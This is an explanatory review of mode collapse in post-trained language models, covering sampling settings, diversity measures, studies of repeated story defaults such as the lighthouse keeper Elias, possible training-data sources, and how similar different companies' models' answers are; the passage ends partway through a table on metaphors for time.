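# Mode collapse in aligned language models: why vague prompts lead to the same few answers

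## What mode collapse means and how it is measured

A language model shows mode collapse when its outputs concentrate on a few answers, although many others would be equally acceptable. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model for a joke about coffee. Five separate requests produce the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged, even though many other coffee jokes would fit the request.

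An underspecified prompt is one that many different answers would satisfy, such as "Write a story." A model that answers "Paris" every time it is asked for the capital of France is working as it should, because that question has only one correct answer. A model's default answer is the one it gives most often to an underspecified prompt. Narrow defaults are a nuisance for people who use chat models to brainstorm or write fiction, and a more serious problem for researchers who use them to simulate a varied population or generate training data. Most researchers connect the narrowing with the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, but they disagree about whether that training creates the narrow defaults or exposes and strengthens preferences the raw model already had.

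### How a model produces an answer

A language model defines a probability distribution over texts. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

To write an answer, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls this procedure ancestral sampling. Each answer is therefore a sample, and asking the same question five times produces five samples.

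If a model tells one joke with probability q, five independent requests all return that joke with probability q⁵. This is about 50% when q is 0.87 and still about 5% when q is 0.55. The five identical jokes in the coffee example therefore suggest a concentrated distribution but don't show how concentrated it is, which is why the important studies take many more samples.

Small differences in the probability of each token also compound quickly. If a model gives every token in a twenty-token joke a probability of 0.99, it produces that exact joke 82 percent of the time. At 0.8 per token, which is still high, it produces the joke about 1 percent of the time.

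Users and developers can change how the software samples without changing the model. The best-known setting is temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and then divides by the total so that the results again sum to one:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) write the same formula in terms of the model's raw scores, which they divide by the temperature T before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower one sharpens it and a higher one flattens it, but the tokens' ranking by probability always stays the same.

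Holtzman and colleagues also introduced top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling. At each step, the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. They wanted to cut off what they call the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up often enough to disrupt a text. Without a cut-off, the text they sampled from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, soon became incoherent.

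The table applies both settings to an invented distribution for the word after "Why did the coffee".

| Next word | Model's probability (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| file | 80% | 96.4% | 56.5% | 84.2% |
| go | 15% | 3.4% | 24.5% | 15.8% |
| cross | 4% | 0.2% | 12.6% | 0 |
| sing | 1% | 0.02% | 6.3% | 0 |

Low temperature and a strict top-p both reduce variety regardless of how a model was trained, so a comparison between two models means little unless they use the same settings.

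### How developers train a chat model

The first stage of training produces a base model, which learns only to continue text. If a user asks it for a joke about coffee, it may write one or continue with a list of similar requests, since both kinds of text occur on the web. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant.

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute released a copy of the model from every stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes how each copy was trained. The institute trained the base model on about 6 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of a second mix.

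Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now from example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Developers trained Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it answers, on about 2.3 million examples, with answers from just two other language models. They trained Instruct, which answers directly, on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.

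The next stage, preference optimisation, makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer raters would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). For Olmo 3, DPO used roughly 200,000 pairs for Think and 260,000 for Instruct.

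The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or code with tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Think's training used about 105,000 prompts at this stage. RLVR does not grade jokes, because no program can check whether a coffee joke is the right one, but it does change the same network that generates them.

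The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists the stages in this order, but developers can choose a different one. The institute also released RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

### What the term covers

In statistics, the mode of a distribution is its most probable value. The phrase "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator in which one network makes pictures while another tries to tell them from real ones. A GAN that has seen ten kinds of object might learn to draw only three of them. Researchers can detect this by running a classifier over the output and counting which labels appear, but the count can mislead. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) found that some GANs that covered every label were still less varied than the original images. Stories and jokes have no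 complete list of labels, so researchers usually compare a language model's output with the base model's output or human writing instead.

Mode collapse is a property of a single model's answers and differs from "model collapse," which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. In model collapse, developers train each new model on the previous model's output, and the rarer kinds of text gradually disappear. The two can overlap in practice, since much fine-tuning data (Olmo 3's included) now comes from other models.

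Some researchers extend "mode collapse" to repetition within a single text. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, for example, deals with outputs that loop or lose variety as they go on. A model can avoid such loops within a story and still generate the same story for different users.

The coffee joke shows a lack of variety among one model's answers to a single prompt, but a model can also repeat the same material in answers to quite different prompts. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) relays an extreme example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. While he was at OpenAI, the company accidentally trained a GPT model too hard towards positive sentiment, and whatever opening it received, the model's continuation ended up at a wedding party. This is an anecdote, and the team tried only openings from fiction.

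Finally, different companies' models can resemble each other. In a blog post about their paper, Zhang and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all giving the same coffee joke. One kind of sameness does not imply another. Three models could each always tell the same joke, but a different joke from the other two. Or a model could write sixteen quite different stories for every prompt, but the same sixteen every time.

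### Measuring variety

The simplest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and n-gram diversity is the number of distinct n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. Longer texts repeat more words, so Karouzos and colleagues instead divide by the number of distinct n-grams that random drawing would produce at that length.

Semantic diversity, meaning how much the answers differ in meaning, needs another tool. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings serves as their similarity. For K answers with embeddings e₁ … e_K, the usual score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

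D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j

A score of 0 means that all the answers map to the same point. Some papers instead report the average similarity, where a high number means little variety.

An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose a model offers these three ideas for a short film:

- A widow finds her husband's letters in the attic.
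- Under the roof, an old woman reads what he once wrote her.
- Boxes upstairs hold notes from the man she buried.

These share hardly any words, but they are one idea. Now suppose it offers these:

- A widow finds letters in the attic.
- A plumber finds lions in the attic.
- A general finds snow in the attic.

The wording barely changes, but the films would have little in common. Suppose a reader who judges only the plots gives each pair in the first set a similarity of 0.9 and each pair in the second a similarity of 0.2. The table below shows the resulting scores. Its last column is the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct answers the set contains.

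| Set of ideas | Distinct words ÷ all words | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plot, three wordings | 0.90 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Three plots, one wording | 0.52 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

Real models behave like the first set. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a story about a bear, three answers all opened with an old bear ambling through mist or an autumn forest, along a path it had walked for fifteen or twenty years. Karouzos and colleagues measured the same pattern on creative writing prompts. Between the base model and the finished Think model, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the mean distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by wording alone, post-training would have seemed to make the stories more varied.

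Friedman and Dieng took the idea behind the Vendi Score from ecology, where researchers summarise the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species, calculated as the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. The same calculation works on simple answers. When asked to name a US state, a model in Zhang and colleagues' paper answered California 95 percent of the time, Texas 4.8 percent and Ohio 0.2 percent. The effective number of states is about 1.2, out of a possible 50.

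Stories do not fall into species so neatly, so the Vendi Score starts from similarities. For n answers, write all the pairwise similarities into an n × n table K, with ones down the diagonal, and divide the table by n. The eigenvalues λ₁ … λₙ of the result are never negative and sum to one, so they can play the part of the species' shares:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 when all the answers are identical and n, the number of answers, when they are completely dissimilar. Karouzos and colleagues took sixteen answers to each creative writing prompt and found an effective number of 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the finished models.

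An effective number also avoids a weakness of average distance. Suppose a model's answers fall into m equally common groups that have nothing in common. In a large sample, the average distance is then about 1 − 1/m. Going from two groups to one lowers the average distance from 0.5 to 0, but going from fifty to twenty-five lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.96. The Vendi Score falls by half in both cases. A study that relies on average distance can therefore easily detect a severe collapse but overlook a moderate one.

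Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) systematically tested such measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They separated diversity into variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are), then built datasets in which only one of these changed at a time. Several alternatives beat average distance on all three, and a measure called Graph Entropy did best overall. But each dataset had 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for studies with sixteen answers per prompt.

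None of these scores measures quality. Sixteen unrelated pieces of gibberish would score as very diverse, and base models do produce more bad answers than finished ones. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measure diversity among the correct answers alone. They point out that the Vendi Score doesn't independently support an average distance computed from the same embeddings, because anything the embeddings miss affects both. They also score each prompt separately before averaging, so a wedding party in every story could go unnoticed if the stories differed enough in other ways.

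Researchers can also measure mode collapse by counting recurring words. For example, they might collect a thousand stories and count how many contain a lighthouse or a character with a particular name. This is cruder than comparing embeddings, but it can catch specific details that recur across stories. It requires no embedding model, works across prompts and across models from different companies, and is easy for readers to check. However, it requires a baseline, because some words are common in everyone's stories, and it misses ideas repeated in different words.

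### Early history

The November 2022 post by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, popularized the term for language models. It compared two OpenAI models that are no longer in use, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied, in nearly the same words, that there is no one answer to this question. It often gave the next token a probability above 99 percent. When janus edited the reply partway through and let the model continue, the text usually returned to the same ending.

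Random numbers gave a cleaner test because the right distribution is known. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the prompt often changed text-davinci-002's top answer, usually to 33 or 42, and the top answer's probability ranged from 10 to 70 percent. But text-davinci-002 gave a relatively flat distribution when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, so the narrowing depended on how the request was written.

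In the post's original title, janus attributed the collapse to RLHF. It soon turned out that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and janus changed the title and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post from March 2023, reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. It found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF model, and some cases where RLHF models' outputs were less concentrated than those of base models. The behaviour janus recorded was real, but many readers took from the post an explanation that was wrong for text-davinci-002.

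In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), Sil Hamilton studied 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write as different kinds of author. Hamilton attributed this to overfitting during alignment, but comparing one company's finished models can show the trend but not which part of training caused it.

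## What chatbots write when asked only for a story

The simplest way to find a model's defaults is to ask it for a story and say nothing else. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories this way from four models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that reasons before it answers. They used five one-line requests, all minor variations on "Write a story" or "Tell me a story," and sent each request to each model 1,000 times.

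Just over half of the stories (51.2%) contain the word "lighthouse," and 48.1% contain "keeper." Elias appears in 26.5% of them, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret." A typical story from Gemini adds an unusual detail, a captured nebula, to the common name, job and setting. Elias has kept a lighthouse at the edge of the world for forty years, and every night he climbs 212 steps to tend a ball of the nebula.

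The study's best-known figure is that 88.3% of the stories contain at least one of eleven words. To find these words, Hamilton and Mimno used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to extract the locations, first names and professions from every story. They checked that each one occurred in the text and split longer phrases into single words. For each story, they kept only the word in each category that was most common across the whole collection. They then dropped any word that fewer than half of the models had produced. After they removed some incoherent entries, 663 words remained: 247 locations, 71 names and 345 professions.

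To shorten the list, the researchers counted how many stories the most common words in each category cover as more words are added. Coverage rises steeply at first and then levels off, and changepoint analysis, a statistical method, finds where the slope changes. The words before the first change became the core list: Elias, Mara and Elara; keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor; and lighthouse. Adding the 50 words from the next stretch of the curve raises coverage to 98%.

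This method selects the eleven words because they are common in these particular stories, which partly guarantees a high figure. But the words are also much rarer in human writing. Hamilton and Mimno searched 272,600 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from ideas that other users post. "Lighthouse" appears in 235 of them, "Elias" in 50 and "Elara" in three. The whole list would reach at most 1.4% of the Reddit stories, even if no story contained more than one of the words. Length doesn't explain the difference, since both sets average between 600 and 700 words per story.

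The Reddit writers were responding to many different ideas, which made their subjects more varied. A fairer baseline, which the study lacks, would come from asking a few thousand people to write a story, telling them nothing else, and then picking the eleven best words for that collection in the same way. Those stories would have to be very different from other human fiction to close the gap, but they might make 88.3% look a little less extreme.

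All four models write about lighthouses, but they use different names. The table shows how often each model used five of the words, per million words of its own stories.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | under 1 | 10,718 | 85 |
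| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara almost entirely in GPT's, and Elara mostly in Olmo's. Claude seldom used any of the three names. Hamilton and Mimno write in their abstract that the models differ little, but that can only be true of the list as a whole. Pooling all four models also makes the rates misleading. GPT wrote about half of the words in the collection, so Mara has the highest pooled rate of any word on the list even though Elias appears in far more stories.

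Hamilton and Mimno chose these four small, cheap models so they could afford more samples. They say larger models in the same families write similar stories, but they give no counts.

### Default names

Several people have counted character names with other models and prompts. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Their prompts asked for more than just a story, since each story had to include five given pictograms in a fixed order. When the models received no instructions about names, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters on average. Two characters drawn at random from the same model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name.

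The names that models favour are mostly not the ones popular in real life. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the five most frequent generated names in each language with the five most frequent in official name registers. In English, Spanish and German, the two lists had no name in common. In French they shared only Leo, which led both lists but accounted for 16.6% of generated characters and only 0.7% of births. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the top five generated names in all four languages, while other favourites were common only in some. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, often used Tiber in English but never in Spanish or French.

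Reasoning didn't reduce the repetition either. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared versions of four model families with and without a reasoning mode, and the reasoning versions repeated names slightly more. The team generated its stories between May and July 2026, so the counts don't cover models released that autumn.

The most extreme result comes from a very small experiment in Voss's *AI Names*, which asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 only for a character's name, 100 times for each kind of character. Claude named the software developer Marcus Chen all 100 times. It named the woman living in York Eleanor every time, though with fifteen different surnames. But for "the protagonist," the vaguest description on the list, it gave 55 different full names, and the most frequent, Mara Chen, came up only 11 times. A vague request therefore doesn't always produce the narrowest answers. Claude seems to associate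 "software developer" with one particular person and "the protagonist" with a group of similar ones (40 of the 100 protagonists were called Elena).

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tracked such names across versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. They wrote 30 prompts for a fictional expert, such as a marine biologist or the lead author of an invented paper, and ran each prompt once per version. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers. Elara Voss, the most common name from GPT, appeared in at most 23% of any version's answers. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, used Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers, but the later Sonnet 4.6 used that name in only 6%.

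Brzozowski and Chung conclude that Anthropic actively suppressed the name, but they offer no evidence from inside the company, and a change in training data could have had the same effect by accident. The decline also doesn't mean that Claude's names became more varied. The table of results covers only four names, and another name may have taken over unnoticed, just as Elena Vasquez had replaced an earlier favourite, Elena Rodriguez. The samples are also small, with only 30 answers per version, so a single answer moves the figure by more than three percentage points.

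They also argue that models invent characters in fixed groups. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for two experts, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appeared together in 23% of the answers. But Elena appeared in 60% of the answers and Marcus in 30%, so chance alone would have paired them in about 18%. The evidence from Claude Opus 4 is stronger, because 20% of its answers contained both names, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

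*The Eleanor Chen Effect* (LovelyCeres, 2025), a pseudonymous report written with Claude, describes ten stories that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in response to a single prompt asking for a metafictional story about AI and grief. According to the text, seven protagonists were named Eleanor or a variant of it, but the accompanying table lists six, four of them named Eleanor Chen. Three of the stories were titled "The Algorithm of Absence." Ten stories from one unusual prompt can't establish how often Claude writes about Eleanor Chen in general, but the result fits the larger counts.

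### Elias Thorne in the press

News outlets covered the lighthouse study in June 2026, usually using the character's full name, Elias Thorne. *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026), an article for the technology site 404 Media, credits the software engineer Daniel May with noticing the character first. May found that people had hardly searched Google for the name before late 2025 and that searches spiked in early 2026. He also found Elias Thorne listed on Amazon as the author of alternative-medicine handbooks on cancer, a book about Greek mythology and a psychological thriller.

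Invented experts are also credited with fake research papers. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 of these on Zenodo, an open research repository. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, although they had searched for the names of two nonexistent journals, not for hers. These cases show that people publish text containing the models' default names, but not how often a model produces those names, because one person with an automated script can upload hundreds of papers.

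Some of the coverage also misreported the numbers. The summary at the top of IBM's *Why every AI writes the same story about a lighthouse keeper* (2026) states that 88% of AI-generated stories feature a lighthouse keeper named Elias Thorne. The actual figure, 88.3%, is the share of stories that contain at least one of eleven words, and a story about a baker would count. VICE's *The Strange Case of Elias Thorne* puts Elias the lighthouse keeper in nearly two-thirds of the stories, but Elias appears in only 26.5%. The two-thirds figure counts stories with some combination of "Elias," "lighthouse" and "keeper." Hamilton and Mimno extracted only first names, so their counts don't show how many Eliases had the surname Thorne.

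In his own, much smaller test, May asked eight models for a ten-sentence story, according to IBM. Four wrote about a lighthouse keeper, and two of those four named the keeper Elias.

### Looking for the source in the training data

If models simply reproduced the kinds of stories in their training data, lighthouse keepers named Elias should be common there. Companies rarely publish that data, but the Allen Institute released Olmo 3's. Hamilton and Mimno searched the data from each stage of training for the eleven words.

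Hamilton and Mimno first looked at human fiction. In CONLIT, a collection of contemporary books totalling about 287 million words, "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words. It appears about 900 times as often in the generated stories. Rates in the Reddit stories are similarly low. They then looked at Olmo 3's pre-training data, about 3.9 billion documents, most of them written by people, and trained a small classifier to pick out the fiction. The core words were slightly more common in the fiction than in the rest, but still rare.

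The post-training data came closer. The classifier found 78,958 stories there, and 3,053 of them, a little under 4%, contained at least one core word. Some of the 78,958 are probably not stories, because in a test on published books, about a quarter of the passages the classifier labelled as fiction were not fiction.

Hamilton and Mimno compare these sources with the combined stories of all four models. Olmo's stories alone make a better comparison, because the companies behind the other three models have not published their training data. The rates below are again per million words.

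| Word | Published books | Reddit stories | Pre-training fiction | Post-training fiction | Olmo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

Elara is the most common of the three names in both Olmo's stories and the fiction in its post-training data, followed by Elias and then Mara. In the books, the Reddit stories and the pre-training fiction, Mara is the most common. This is what one would expect if post-training data determined which names became defaults, though three names are too few to prove it. The data alone doesn't explain how often Olmo uses its default names and words. "Elara" is about 60 times as common in Olmo's stories as in the stories it learned from, and "lighthouse" is almost 200 times as common.

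Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small number of stories had a disproportionately large influence. That may be right, but Olmo may instead be closely following the training examples most relevant to the prompt. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and people who want fan fiction usually ask for it. For a request like "Write a story," the examples that matter most are the ones that answer an equally vague request. The data may contain only a few hundred of those, and many may be about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno don't report what the training data contains for such requests, but they did find that the lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic fiction, where one would expect to find answers to vague prompts.

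The core words also become more common in the data for later stages of training.

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

These counts describe the datasets, and the model's own stories at each stage might look quite different. The share of lighthouse stories also varies a lot between the datasets' sources. It is 2.6% in stories derived from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 20.4% in a set of exercises in following several instructions at once. A change in the mix of sources could therefore account for the rise.

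The DPO figure is also hard to interpret because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs give the model no particular reason to favour lighthouses. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so a lighthouse in the dataset doesn't mean that training rewarded one.

Hamilton and Mimno traced where the words occur, which narrows down the possible sources of the lighthouses but can't establish the cause. A causal test would be to delete the 3,053 stories, repeat the post-training and ask the new model for stories. If the lighthouses disappeared, those examples would be the source; otherwise, the cause would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in the base model, which Hamilton and Mimno did not sample.

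It also doesn't establish where these stories first came from. Other language models wrote much of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, so its lighthouse stories may be copies of theirs. In an email to Cole, Hamilton suggested that the stories go back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Of the million conversations in WildChat, 166 include the name Elias, often in the familiar lighthouse style. Developers trained models on WildChat, then used those models to generate data for newer ones.

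Copying between models would explain why different companies' chatbots write about lighthouses. It explains the names less well, because models that copied from a common source should all use the same name most often, unless later training changed which name that was. The WildChat stories in Olmo's data also have one of the lowest shares of core words of any source. Even if later models did copy from GPT-3.5, that would not explain why GPT-3.5 wrote about Elias in the first place.

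### The safe-default explanation

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual material, leaving mild, old-fashioned stories with characters no one owns, such as an elderly clockmaker. This would explain why models write these stories rather than the thousands of others in the data. Several topics in Olmo 3's post-training fiction contain adult content or crude humour, and many of the stories use characters that belong to media companies, but Olmo rarely writes anything of the kind when asked for a story.

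If this is right, stories with famous characters or sex scenes should turn up more often among the rejected answers in preference data than among the preferred ones. Lighthouse stories should also become more common once training against such content begins. A model trained without this step should write fewer lighthouse stories and more fan fiction, even if its other training examples were exactly the same.

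The existing evidence fits the idea that chatbots' stories are alike because training favours harmless ones, but doesn't test it. The bakers, blacksmiths and innkeepers in the generated stories suggest a quiet village in the past, and core words make up a larger share of the preference data than of the fine-tuning data. But while avoiding risky material can explain why a chatbot doesn't write about Pikachu, it can't by itself explain why so many of the remaining stories are the same. A story about a bus driver named Kevin is just as safe as one about a lighthouse keeper named Elias, and so are millions of others.

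An experiment by Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggests how the two might fit together. They gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. The top name's share of characters fell to 8%, but names that had been rare became new favourites. Gemma, for example, started calling characters Hemlock. If safety training works in a similar way, it might help determine which story a model falls back on, while something else makes it fall back on so few. An instruction in a prompt is very different from training, though, so this is only an analogy.

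Two studies of character types give the explanation some indirect support. In *Breaking the Assistant Mold*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026) examined how characters behave when they are created with two existing methods. One method asks a language model for characters directly, and the other adapts descriptions from a large bank of personas. With each method, the researchers created 1,000 characters for ten settings, half realistic and half fantastical, and had GPT-4o play them. The characters overwhelmingly agreed with conventional morality when given statements about right and wrong. They also nearly always answered everyday questions directly, where real people might dodge the question or refuse.

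Qraitem and colleagues attribute the characters' agreeableness to the way developers train assistants. This is plausible because the characters behave like helpful chatbots, but the researchers tested no base model, so they can't tell whether post-training is the cause. GPT-4o's answers became much more varied when the character descriptions specified a moral outlook or a habit of evading questions, so the model can play other kinds of people even though it defaults to agreeable villagers.

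In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared protagonists in stories written by language models and by people. They took 200 stories from the Reddit forum r/shortstories, had a language model write a prompt to match each one, and gave the prompts to eight models, which produced 4,400 stories. They then used a language model to classify each protagonist on eight contrasts from literary theory, such as whether the character changes or stays the same. On most contrasts, people and models leaned the same way. The clearest difference was that most human writers left the protagonist's story unresolved, while the models usually resolved it. The generated protagonists were also more likely to change and to be stylised types, like the wise old man of a fairy tale.

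Brei and colleagues say the models tend to "play it safe," but this is a different kind of safety from the one Hamilton and Mimno describe. A tidy ending is conventional, but an unresolved one would be neither obscene nor a breach of copyright. Raters could have pushed the models toward tidy endings simply because they liked neat, uplifting stories, without any concern about risk. The measurements also warrant caution because human annotators agreed only moderately on the eight contrasts, the model that classified the stories had also written some of them, and the newest models in the study were already old when it appeared.

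Testing the safe-default explanation would require at least two versions of the same base model. Researchers would fine-tune both on the same stories, including those about lighthouses, then train only one to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters. They would ask each version for several thousand stories with no further instructions. If the explanation is right, the safety-trained version would write about lighthouse keepers much more often. If both wrote about them equally often, avoiding risky content could not be the reason. Researchers outside the big companies could run this experiment because Olmo's data and training checkpoints are public, but Hamilton and Mimno left the question to future work.

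## How alike the answers of different companies' models are

The four models in the lighthouse study shared a setting but favoured different names. Jiang, Chai and colleagues compared models on a much wider range of requests in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They took 37,426 messages to GPT-4 from WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and had the newer GPT-4o pick out those with many acceptable answers. The resulting set, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 requests. More than half are for creative writing, and many others are for ideas, explanations or answers to hypothetical questions.

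The team gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They compared the embeddings of the answers. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

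Some answers also shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" (the word "bold" was in the request). Two Qwen models from the same company, Alibaba, gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

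### What a similarity of 0.81 means

A cosine similarity of 0.81 means little without a baseline, and it does not mean that two answers share 81% of their words or ideas. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher, because they are about the same thing.

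Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline. They took answers from 43 of the original models and measured the similarity between answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. They identified the ideas both by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the texts. The median similarity was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labels, so the answers of two models at the bottom of Jiang and colleagues' range may share little more than a topic and a style.

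Schaeffer and colleagues still found a real effect. Between 20% and 32% of their different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. But Jiang and colleagues' test compared repeated answers from a single model, so it is better evidence that each model repeats itself than that different companies' models agree.

Human answers make a better baseline. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 open-weight models 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a dataset in which each prompt has about three answers written by volunteers. They used the same embedding model as the other two teams, so the table shows the results side by side, although the prompts and language models differed.

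| Pair of answers | Typical similarity |
|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 0.11 |
| Same request, two people | 0.66 |
| Same request, different ideas (models) | 0.70–0.72 |
| Same request, two models (Davey and colleagues) | 0.75 |
| Same request, two models (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.71–0.82 |
| Same request, one model twice | 0.86 |

Answers from different models are more alike than answers from different people, but only by 0.09. Asking a second model instead of asking the first one again recovers about half of the variety that a group of people would offer. The gap appeared in every language except Basque, where the people's answers were more alike. Part of the gap could come from length, since the models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers. Davey and colleagues ruled out length as the reason a single model repeats itself, but did not run the same check on pairs of models.

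Embedding similarity is also only a rough guide to the similarity readers notice. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning, while a measure that matched the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. One pair scored 0.85 on the team's embedding model, but the readers gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity because the two answers covered different points and looked nothing alike on the page.

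### Metaphors for time

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* avoids some of these problems because readers can judge the ideas for themselves. Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models for a metaphor about time 50 times and plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions. The answers formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver."

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the second cluster. A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in an embedding, so they had a language model read each answer and record what it compared time to. They did this for 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues collected from 43 models, and for 750 new answers from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

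| Time compared to | 43 original models | 15 newer models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| A weaver | 3.3% | 13.6% |

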